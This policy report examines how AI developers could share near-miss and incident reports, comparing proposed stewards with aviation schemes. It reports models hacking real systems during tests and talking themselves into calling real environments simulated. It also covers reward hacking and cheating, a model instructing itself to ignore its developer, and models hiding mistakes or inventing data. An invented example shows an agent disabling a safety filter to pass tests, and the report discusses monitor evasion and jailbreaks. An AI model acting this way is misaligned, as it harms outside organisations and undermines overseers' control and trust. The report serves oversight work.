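Anthropic's response to the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that lessons transfer between developers. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

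The search found all three incidents by its second day. If Anthropic had run it in April and reported the incidents to a steward, OpenAI would have had a warning before its own agents left their first message.

A shared supplier then led to a fourth incident. Anthropic's three had involved test environments supplied by Irregular, which Anthropic and Irregular had both wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Meta said that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service during a test. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". A steward that knew which suppliers its contributors used could have warned Meta the day it heard from Anthropic.

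Models from different developers also misbehave in similar ways, probably because their training is similar. OpenAI blames the Hugging Face attack partly on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a route its developers did not intend. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that a group of agents working on mathematics problems at Google DeepMind also began cheating. Lynch and colleagues had earlier found misbehaviour in models from across the industry.

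A developer's warning may be more useful to other firms than its repairs. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open, so patching OpenAI's flaw would not have helped Anthropic. It did help to check records for agents that had reached the internet when they shouldn't have, which any developer could do. But lessons may not usually spread as readily as they did in these cases, where a very public attack had shown everyone what to look for. Other developers might not respond the same way to a dull report about a faulty monitor.

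### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

An AI pool might have six developers, far fewer members than the airlines' pool. That makes it harder to keep contributors anonymous, but a steward could warn the whole industry by phoning each developer.

AI models also change much faster than aircraft. A Boeing 757 leaves the same turbulence behind it from one year to the next, but the three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents behaved differently from one another. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, but carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and dismissed it, and the newest, a research model, stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. If a steward took six months to describe how a model behaves, the model might no longer be in use. Reports about permissions, monitors and test environments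 should stay useful for longer.

Aviation can divide events by flights or flight hours, but AI has no equivalent. The obvious candidate is the run, one attempt by an AI system at one task. Anthropic's six bad runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. But runs differ enormously in risk, so a developer could halve its rate of near misses per run by adding easy tasks. The test behind the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Safeguards matter even more. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

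A steward could avoid the problem by asking every developer to search for the same behaviour in the same kind of run, much as ASIAS does in its directed studies. AI developers have an advantage here because they can keep a full written record of what an agent did and search it years later.

Those records are sometimes less trustworthy than a flight recorder's. In September OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misbehaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that one unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages, and that others had aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.

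Finally, unlike aircraft, advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so good behaviour in a test after a repair is weak evidence that the repair works. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its next step would be an attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the internet was not real, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

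Such events are easily muddled in the public record. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has two entries for Meta's incident, so anyone counting entries would count it twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the outside company's system, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says there was no damage.

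### What a report should contain

The form below covers what an engineer at another company would need in order to check for the same problem. The incident is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | A coding agent was preparing a software update for customers. It switched off the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, because the filter was making the update fail its tests. |
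| Setting | Real internal work, not a test |
| What the agent was allowed to do | Change the update's code, but not its safety settings |
| Possible harm | Customers could have used the model without the filter until somebody noticed |
| What prevented it | A reviewer read the list of changes two hours before release |
| What failed first | An automatic check that should have blocked the change had not worked for nine days |
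| Whether the agent treated the situation as real | No. Its written reasoning called the update a practice exercise. |
| How often it happened | Staff searched 2,300 similar jobs and found three more in which an agent had switched off a safety check. None reached customers. |
| What other developers may share | The automatic check uses a common open-source tool, which ignored changes to settings files |
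| Repair and result | Agents can no longer change safety settings. Staff repeated the job 200 times and the filter stayed on. |
| Evidence kept | The full log and a copy of the model, which the company will retire in two months |
| Who else knows | Nobody outside the company. Its lawyers are checking whether it must tell a government. |

The form has no field for a working method of attack, because the steward is safer not holding one. It also has no fields for the product's name or release date, although the steward would know which company sent the form.

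Evidence should have its own field because AI companies replace their models quickly. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A steward would rarely need all of that for a near miss, but it could not ask for any of it once the developer had deleted the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI encrypted the research model and restricted access to it (OpenAI, 2026).

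The form should also record how the agent's user reacted, because an irritated reply may be the first sign that something went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from users' responses.

Even a complete form would leave work for an analyst. In the example, 200 clean repetitions show little unless the company also knows how often the agent switched the filter off before the repair. If the agent did so once in 500 attempts, there was a 67% chance of seeing 200 clean repetitions with no repair at all. The analyst would also want to know whether the agent called those repetitions practice exercises too. For the Hugging Face attack, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) took three people a total of six days at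 OpenAI's offices.

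## What AI developers share now and what has been proposed

By the end of August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all learned that their models had got into other organisations' computers. They already had a private channel for warning one another. In March 2025 they had signed an information-sharing agreement with Amazon and Microsoft through the Frontier Model Forum, an association all six belong to.

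### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members may share three kinds of information.

| Category | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
| Threats of unauthorised access to models, or manipulation of them | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
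| Capabilities of concern | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Meanwhile, it tried the easier step of briefing members on research that one of them had already published, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, strengthening safeguards, planning for incidents, improving systems that detect anomalous behaviour, and finding flaws in the recipient's own systems. All nine are restricted to safety and security. A developer that learns how a rival's model gained a hacking skill may therefore use the information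 to design a test, but not to build a better product. Violations would be hard to detect because it is difficult to trace where an engineer got an idea.

The Forum has described only the aims of its legal and technical arrangements, which are to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Like the airlines' contracts with MITRE, the agreement does not make shared information privileged in court. But the first two categories of information it covers resemble the "cyber threat indicators" that the 2015 cybersecurity law protects, which may be one reason the lawyers kept the scope narrow.

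### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May it said the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

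Outsiders can't check this because the Frontier Model Forum did not say how many items were shared or give an example of a repaired safeguard. One member could have supplied nearly everything while the other five only read it. NASA publishes monthly counts of the reports it receives and the alerts it issues, and the Forum could publish similar counts yearly without revealing any flaw. In May the Forum promised further updates over the coming months, but its *Publications* listed none on information sharing by 10 September.

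Sharing collections of jailbreaks is risky because each entry is a working method of attack, and if all six members keep a copy, a thief could steal it from any of them. Developers need the exact wording of a jailbreak to train a model to refuse it, so they can't leave out the method, as a steward could often do with near-miss reports.

The Frontier Model Forum's latest joint project is a way to rate how dangerous a jailbreak is. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. A steward could test its near-miss labels in the same way.

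### Whether the agreement covers a company's own failures

The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses should be reported through voluntary channels. A compulsory system needs a threshold for what companies must report, and many near misses and odd signals will fall below it. The Forum warns that if a government lowers the threshold to catch them, important reports may get lost among trivial ones, and companies may become less willing to share early warnings. It also wants to ensure that taking part in a sharing scheme does not itself create a duty to report to a regulator.

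The Forum's member companies would have to file the compulsory reports, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Still, the argument fits what happened when the American road safety regulator demanded documents on "possible defects" and got denials and evasive wording. The argument is weaker for events that are easy to define. A law could require developers to report every time an agent reaches the internet from a test meant to be isolated, much as offshore operators must report every failed valve. Voluntary schemes can also run short of contributors, as the offshore near-miss programme did.

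The Forum's own voluntary channel may not cover the relevant near misses, even if the Forum is right about such channels. Its examples of vulnerabilities involve attacks on a model or attempts to get around its safeguards, and it defines a threat as something that targets the model. The table applies the published definitions to four near misses of kinds that developers have encountered or could encounter.

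| Near miss | Closest category | What might fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in an isolated training run exchange messages and reach the internet | Capability of concern | Why the isolation failed |
| A monitor misses a forbidden change that an agent has split into small commands | Weakness, if a monitor counts as part of the model's safeguards | What in training led the agent to try |
| A supplier leaves a test environment connected to the internet | None clearly | The whole event, unless the model does something alarming |
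| A developer accidentally grades its model's written reasoning | Weakness, if the error made the model less safe | How the error got past the company's checks |

A sympathetic lawyer could argue that most of these qualify, and the permitted uses would let a recipient act on them. But an engineer who has to ask a lawyer whether a report qualifies may not bother to submit it, and the argument is hardest to make for the causes that other developers most need to know about.

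Events in 2026 suggest that the channel did not carry the most useful warning of the year, though members may have exchanged other warnings in private. A clear account in June of OpenAI's late-May sighting would have given Anthropic reason to search its own tests then instead of in late July. The agreement's wording was probably not the main obstacle, since the sighting had not reached OpenAI's own security leaders.

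### SAFE

In August 2026 a different group of companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed a scheme that would explicitly cover near misses. Nvidia had launched the alliance with nearly 40 companies on 27 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. By 4 August it had more than 120 members and had published a draft of the scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for public comment through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face among the drafters, one of which was a victim of the summer's best-known incident.

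According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report incidents such as an AI system getting into another party's system without permission, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report "certain near misses". An agent's belief that its target was simulated would not excuse the company from reporting, so the rule would cover the case of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had concluded that the internet was not real.

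Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks near misses would be the most valuable reports. Krell says an agent that probes a boundary and fails makes no headlines, but other companies running similar agents need to know about it (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Existing channels for reporting software flaws don't suit such cases, because there may be no patch to issue.

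The alliance cites NASA's aviation scheme as a model, but the two differ at nearly every step.

| Step | SAFE's draft | NASA's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Member organisations | Individual workers, mostly through their airline |
| Warning those affected | The affected organisation as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data | No duty on the reporter |
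| Confidential report | Within four business days | Within 10 days, if the reporter wants the penalty waiver |
| Evidence | The company keeps the prompts, a record of the agent's actions, and its permissions and credentials | NASA relies on the reporter's account and destroys the original |
| Publication | Preliminary findings within 30 days, when appropriate | A selection of de-identified reports, with no deadline |
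| Repair | An update within 90 days | NASA does not ask for one |
| Penalties | No protection | The FAA waives some penalties |

The alliance's comparison with NASA is partly mistaken. The Linux Foundation describes NASA's scheme as a way to analyse and respond to accidents, but the scheme does not protect accident reports and passes them to investigators. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that investigators can use data from an aircraft's flight recorder, and compared the recorder to an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and can monitor everything it does. NASA's analysts work from what people write and say, so Boitano's description is closer to an accident investigation, or to the airlines' pool at MITRE.

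Harness records would give analysts far better evidence than a pilot's recollection, but they are riskier to share. A full record of an agent's break-in may contain customers' data, working passwords and every step of the attack. SAFE would therefore need much stronger security than a scheme that collects a page of text from each reporter.

### The deadlines applied to a real case

OpenAI does not belong to the alliance, but its late-May sighting shows what the deadlines could achieve. If the team saw the forbidden internet access on Thursday 28 May, and the sighting counted as a reportable near miss, SAFE would have had a confidential report by 3 June. That was more than five weeks before agents first ran their code on Hugging Face's computers on 11 July. Preliminary findings would have been due in public by 27 June, two weeks before the attack. The update on repairs would have been due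 on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its full account.

A deadline of four business days is short enough to be useful, and SAFE's analysts could have passed on a warning without knowing the cause. But the deadline would have helped only if the team had told whoever files the company's reports.

Publishing within 30 days could discourage companies from reporting near misses. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim soon finds out, so publication reveals less that was secret. No outsider sees a near miss that stays inside the developer, and the promise of confidentiality may be the only reason the developer would report it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A cautious lawyer could use that phrase to delay almost anything, which would protect near-miss reports but also let companies delay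 disclosing serious incidents. The alliance could solve this by setting a firm deadline for incidents with victims and letting SAFE publish near misses itself, without names, once it has several similar ones.

### Reporting without a safe harbour

SAFE offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose. *flight recorders without immunity*, a commentary by TinyFish, which sells AI agents, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". It points out that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the records a company keeps for SAFE.

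That objection matters more for near misses than for serious incidents. A company that expects a lawsuit has to keep its records anyway, but after a near miss nobody is planning to sue, and the company might otherwise have deleted the logs after a few weeks. If a similar failure injures somebody a year later, the old logs would help prove that the company knew of the danger.

TinyFish adds in *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) that reports would go to the alliance itself instead of an independent body like NASA, and that removing identities is so far only a design principle. The Linux Foundation answers that SAFE should have independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. Independent governance could stop Nvidia from suppressing an embarrassing finding, but it would not determine who reads the raw reports.

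Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Companies that dislike the idea may stay away without complaining to Nvidia, however. The alliance relies on the security industry's habit of sharing threat information, but, as with the ISACs, that habit is weak evidence that companies would report their own failures.

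In a reader comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers would grant AI companies the immunity that pilots get, especially after the summer's disclosures. Flores also notes that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without anybody reporting it, whereas the public learned of the AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. Flores cites ROME, an agent built by the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall caught it escaping, and its developers at first took the escape for an ordinary security breach. They later mentioned the escape as an anecdote in a long technical paper, and the press did not notice it for months.

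Flores's second point weakens the case for both SAFE and a safe harbour. A penalty waiver is worth having only if the regulator might find out some other way. If a near miss would bring a $1 million fine, the waiver is worth about $20,000 to the developer when the chance of discovery is 2%, and $500,000 when it is 50%. So immunity would probably lead developers to report few of the events that only they can see, unless somebody else, such as an auditor, could also find them in the logs.

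Gabriel Accascina, the former United Nations official and pilot who wrote the CircleID article, replied that SAFE would at least offer a common record where none exists. That is true, but he does not explain why a company would add to it.

Accascina's own criticism of SAFE's draft is about who benefits. The draft admits governments only as "non-controlling observers" and gives no role to an international public body. Accascina once reported to NASA after entering restricted airspace by mistake, and values the fact that any pilot can read the lessons from such reports. Accascina proposes that reports stay confidential while lessons are public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone outside the company can review. This rule suits lessons such as "check whether your agents can reach the internet", but the exceptions would have to be wider for lessons that would also help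 attackers find weaknesses.

### Who would take part

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent when the alliance launched, Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, said in the article that the major developers need to take part and that the industry needs rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. Another security executive, John Strand, suspected that many such initiatives were trying to set standards before governments could legislate.

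Two of the Forum's members, Microsoft and Amazon, do take part. Microsoft was there at the launch, and NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* announced that Amazon had joined by 4 August. Many of the other participants use agents rather than build the most advanced models. Uber, for example, monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Such companies could report a great deal about how agents fail in ordinary work, and a contributor would be much harder to identify in a pool of 120 than in a pool of six. But they would rarely see what happens during training or in tests of unreleased models.

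SAFE was still a proposal in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as the current request for comments. The alliance does not appear to have published a revised draft since.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three absent developers want to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They would call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are modelling it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. If it set up its own reporting channel, evidence on AI near misses could be split, with one channel receiving reports from the developers of the most advanced models and the other receiving reports from most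 of the companies that use them.

### Reports from outsiders

Researchers and users also find dangerous flaws, and often tell only one of the companies affected. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called for a central body to pass such reports to every affected developer. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a first attempt at software for this. The person reporting a flaw answers a few questions to classify it, fills in six to 30 fields, and chooses recipients from a suggested list of developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI then produces one machine-readable report for all the recipients.

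FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and MITRE. But it launched in July 2026 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few recipients, and Zhu and colleagues gave no figures for its use. It would also suit an outsider reporting a jailbreak much better than an engineer reporting a near miss. The engineer's employer may be the only company that knows about the event, so the engineer needs somebody to remove the identifying details before anyone else reads the report.

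MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, launched in October 2024, is closer to a steward. It accompanies ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Organisations submit incidents in confidence, and trusted contributors receive anonymised records in return, an exchange much like the airlines'. MITRE does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or whether any AI developer has sent one about its own model. Because ATLAS classifies incidents by the attacker's tactics, an analyst would struggle to file a report about an agent that misbehaved when no attacker was involved.

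## Which institution could hold AI near-miss reports

Outside the Frontier Model Forum's private channel, AI developers have no agreed place to send a warning. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and then did so through a general public inbox. At least nine kinds of institution could act as a steward, and earlier reporting schemes suggest seven criteria for choosing among them.

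### Seven criteria

1. No power to punish. American pilots told NASA what they would not tell the FAA. AI companies have had a similar lesson from the European Union's AI Office, to which OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all.
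2. No commercial stake. A steward whose owners sell AI could profit from a rival's weakness.
3. Funding that neither the reporters nor the regulators can withdraw at will.
4. Legal confidentiality that binds courts and government departments as well as the steward's own staff.
5. Enough technical skill to question an engineer and to recognise the same flaw in two different accounts.
6. Secure facilities, since the store would attract spies.
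7. Authority to warn others, including companies outside the scheme, without first winning the approval of a board or a minister.

The first two criteria should count most in ruling candidates out, because a trade association's commercial interests and a regulator's enforcement powers are hard to remove. Other shortcomings are easier to fix, since a new steward can hire experts and build secure offices, and a legislature can provide confidentiality.

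### The candidates compared

Independence depends on the first three criteria.

| Candidate | Power to punish | Commercial stake | Who could cut off its money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | None over the public; it could expel a member | High, since its members are rivals | Its members |
| Exchange hosted by a foundation, such as SAFE | Little | Moderate, since many participants sell AI or security products | Corporate sponsors |
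| MITRE | None | Low, but it needs federal contracts | Federal agencies |
| University research centre | None | Varies with its grants and its staff's side jobs | Funders, possibly including AI companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None itself, but it works for officials who have some | None | The Commerce Department and Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | None itself, but it works for ministers who have some | None | British ministers |
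| Federal statistical agency | None | None | Congress, and any agency that sponsors the scheme |
| NASA | None over AI companies | None | Congress, and any agency that sponsors the scheme |
| New statutory body | None, if Congress rules it out | None, if Congress rules it out | Congress, unless the law provides a separate income |

The other four criteria determine whether the institution could do the work.

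| Candidate | Legal confidentiality | Technical skill | Secure facilities | Authority to warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Mostly contracts | High, through its members | Little public evidence | Clear for members, doubtful for others |
| Exchange hosted by a foundation | Contracts | High in security, lower in how models are trained | It would have to build them | Yes, if its rules allow |
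| MITRE | Contracts | High in security, with some AI work | Yes, despite the 2024 breach | Only what its contracts allow |
| University research centre | Contracts, and public universities may face records requests | High at a few universities | At a few universities | Yes, if its contracts allow |
| CAISI | Exemption for business secrets, but no privilege in court | High | Yes | Yes, unless superiors object |
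| AISI | Exemption for information given in confidence | High | Yes | Yes, unless ministers object |
| Federal statistical agency | Very strong, under CIPSEA | Low in AI | Yes | Limited, since it may use reports only for statistics |
| NASA | Its aviation rules don't cover AI | High in human error, lower in AI | Yes | Yes, as it does in aviation |
| New statutory body | Whatever Congress grants | It would have to recruit | It would have to build them | Whatever Congress grants |

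The Frontier Model Forum could start soonest because its members already have an agreement. However, its staff would have trouble sharing a warning that embarrassed most of those members. If four of the six had the same faulty monitor, the staff would need the cooperation of those four companies, which help fund the Forum, to tell anyone else. Any one company would find it harder to control an exchange with 120 participants, but a security firm that read about a new weakness there might start selling a remedy before the other members had checked their own systems.

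NASA could not punish AI developers, just as it cannot punish pilots, but it would lack the expertise it brought to aviation. It could still train another steward's analysts, since few people know more than its staff about getting useful accounts from nervous professionals.

A statistical agency has the best legal protection but would probably be the slowest to warn anyone. CIPSEA restricts it to describing groups, which conflicts with issuing an urgent alert based on one developer's report. The agency's lawyers might approve an alert that revealed nothing about the source, but they would have to do so within hours.

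### How MITRE nearly lost its catalogue of software flaws

MITRE neither sells AI models nor regulates anyone, but its independence is limited because most of its money comes from the federal government. In April 2025, its federal contract to run the CVE program, the catalog of software vulnerabilities that the security industry relies on, nearly expired.

Since 1999 MITRE has run Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that gives each publicly known software flaw a number. Security teams around the world use these numbers to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. On 15 April 2025 a MITRE vice president warned the catalogue's board that federal funding would run out the next day. After a public outcry, CISA extended the contract by 11 months. Several board members announced a separate foundation to take over the catalogue, arguing that a worldwide service should not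 depend on one government sponsor.

The whole catalogue was put at risk even though nobody had accused MITRE of bias or poor work, or interfered with an entry. A subtler danger of relying on a single sponsor is that the steward's managers may soften a warning that would embarrass the sponsor, even if nobody asks them to. Federal agencies use AI models themselves, so some near misses would involve the agency that funds the steward.

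An endowment would solve this problem because developers could not threaten to withdraw money they had already paid. Suppose a steward employs 25 people at an average cost of $400,000 each, including offices and security, or $10 million a year. If it can safely spend 4% of its endowment each year, it needs $250 million, or about $42 million from each of six developers. However, nobody could cut off funding if the steward became lazy or useless. As a compromise, developers could pay five years in advance, so that an offended contributor could not quickly harm the steward, but a failing steward would eventually have to justify further funding.

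### Whether a model tester can keep a secret

CAISI and AISI test advanced models for the American and British governments, so their staff already have much of the skill a steward needs. They could also check more easily than any other candidate whether a problem reported by one developer affects others. For example, if a developer reported that its monitor missed a forbidden change split into small commands, AISI could try the same trick on any other developers' systems it had access to, then tell each developer its own result. The other developers would not have to search for the problem themselves or know who had reported it.

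But the same knowledge puts a tester in an awkward position. Suppose a developer reports the weakness in confidence, and days later the institute has to advise ministers on whether that developer's next model is safe to release. The testers must either look for the weakness, which uses a confidential report against the company that sent it, or avoid looking and give ministers advice that they know may be wrong.

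The institute could put its stewards and testers in separate teams and forbid them to discuss reports with each other. That would protect developers better, but the testers would lose the information that made the arrangement attractive. Both teams would still answer to the same minister. In 2025 the British government gave AISI a team to study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and so to the administration that forced Anthropic to take two models offline. CAISI's director could honestly promise not to volunteer what a developer had said, but not to refuse a White House order to disclose it.

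A law could make the promise credible, as CIPSEA does for statistical agencies, but neither institute has one for near misses. Even with one, the testers would still face Thursday's dilemma, because they cannot forget what they have read.

A better arrangement would keep the steward separate and let it commission tests. The steward could ask AISI to run the same check on every model it could access, without explaining why. AISI would learn that somebody was worried about split commands, and might find out which systems were vulnerable, but it would not learn who had sent the report. Developers would have to agree beforehand that AISI could not pass the results to regulators, or they would have the same reason to keep quiet.

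### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
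2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has since agreed to form its team and hire an auditor by 31 December, to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by that same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

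None of the four layers requires a company to tell its rivals about a near miss. Information travels upward inside each company, from the engineers to the board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to design a sharing scheme. But Amazon and Microsoft, which already share information under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, are not among the six signatories, so a scheme limited to signatories would leave them out.

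Outside auditors could help a steward without replacing it. An auditor who reads a developer's logs might find an event that never reached management, such as OpenAI's late-May sighting of agents on the internet. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the findings go to the company's board. If two developers hired the same auditor, the auditor could discover a weakness they shared and still have to keep each client's information confidential from the other.

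Developers could use the auditor's contract to require checks for unreported near misses. Once a year, the auditor would sample events from the logs, decide which ones counted as near misses, and check whether the steward had received them. The auditor would need to tell the steward only how many were missing. These checks would also make a penalty waiver more valuable, because unreported near misses would be more likely to be discovered.

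Audits also create a legal risk. On 3 December the Justice Department cited the accord in guidance on how companies should control their AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department expects rigorous internal controls and promises to "investigate and prosecute" misconduct, although it says it will not act as a general regulator of AI. Prosecutors may therefore treat a voluntary promise as the standard for a careful company. An auditor's frank account of a near miss could then become evidence that a company fell short, so cautious companies may prefer auditors who write less down.

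### The task force's own reporting channel

Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, and within days it had an incident to consider. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the task force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups.

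Anthropic told the government that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but went to the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

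The task force responded by telling AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, to design a process for doing so. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They had some reason to complain, since Anthropic's disclosure came months after the first applications. But Fischer and Presta find no federal statute that clearly requires such reports, and the task force discussed no new rules at its first meeting.

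This channel may suit incidents that affect the government or the public, because officials can protect systems that a private steward cannot. It would work poorly for near misses, because developers would be admitting them to a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, runs the FTC, which can take companies to court.

The task force's approach may have softened in November, but accounts of the change differ. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from Emergent, a company that sells AI software, describes officials urging federal agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report incidents for 12 months. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes an effort to get critical sectors to report attacks, and EconoTimes, citing Reuters,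 gives a similar account. If the latter two are right, the relief is meant for organizations that are attacked, such as a bank targeted by an AI agent, and may not protect the company that built the agent.

Even Emergent's version would do little to reassure developers, because it would not protect them from action by California, and its year of leniency could end while lawyers were still arguing over a report filed in the eleventh month.

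The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI, 120 days after it adopted its charter on 15 October. It has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, and Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists "model control and accountability" as one of the report's three subjects. The advisers could recommend a separate institution to hold near-miss reports. A private regulator could also hold them. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation followed FINRA, which can fine stockbrokers and expel them from the industry, it would still fail the first criterion.

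### Proposals for NIST, a hybrid system and a new body

In 2024 members of Congress proposed giving part of the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the non-regulatory agency that houses CAISI. The Secure AI Act, from Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis, would have had NIST and CISA track flaws in AI systems and would have created a public database of voluntary reports on AI incidents. A House bill from Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer would have added AI flaws to NIST's National Vulnerability Database. Neither became law before that Congress ended.

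NIST would be a natural choice to develop common definitions, but its existing database is public, which makes it unsuitable for companies' confidential near-miss reports. The database also depends on NIST's budget, and in 2024 the agency fell thousands of entries behind in analysing ordinary software flaws.

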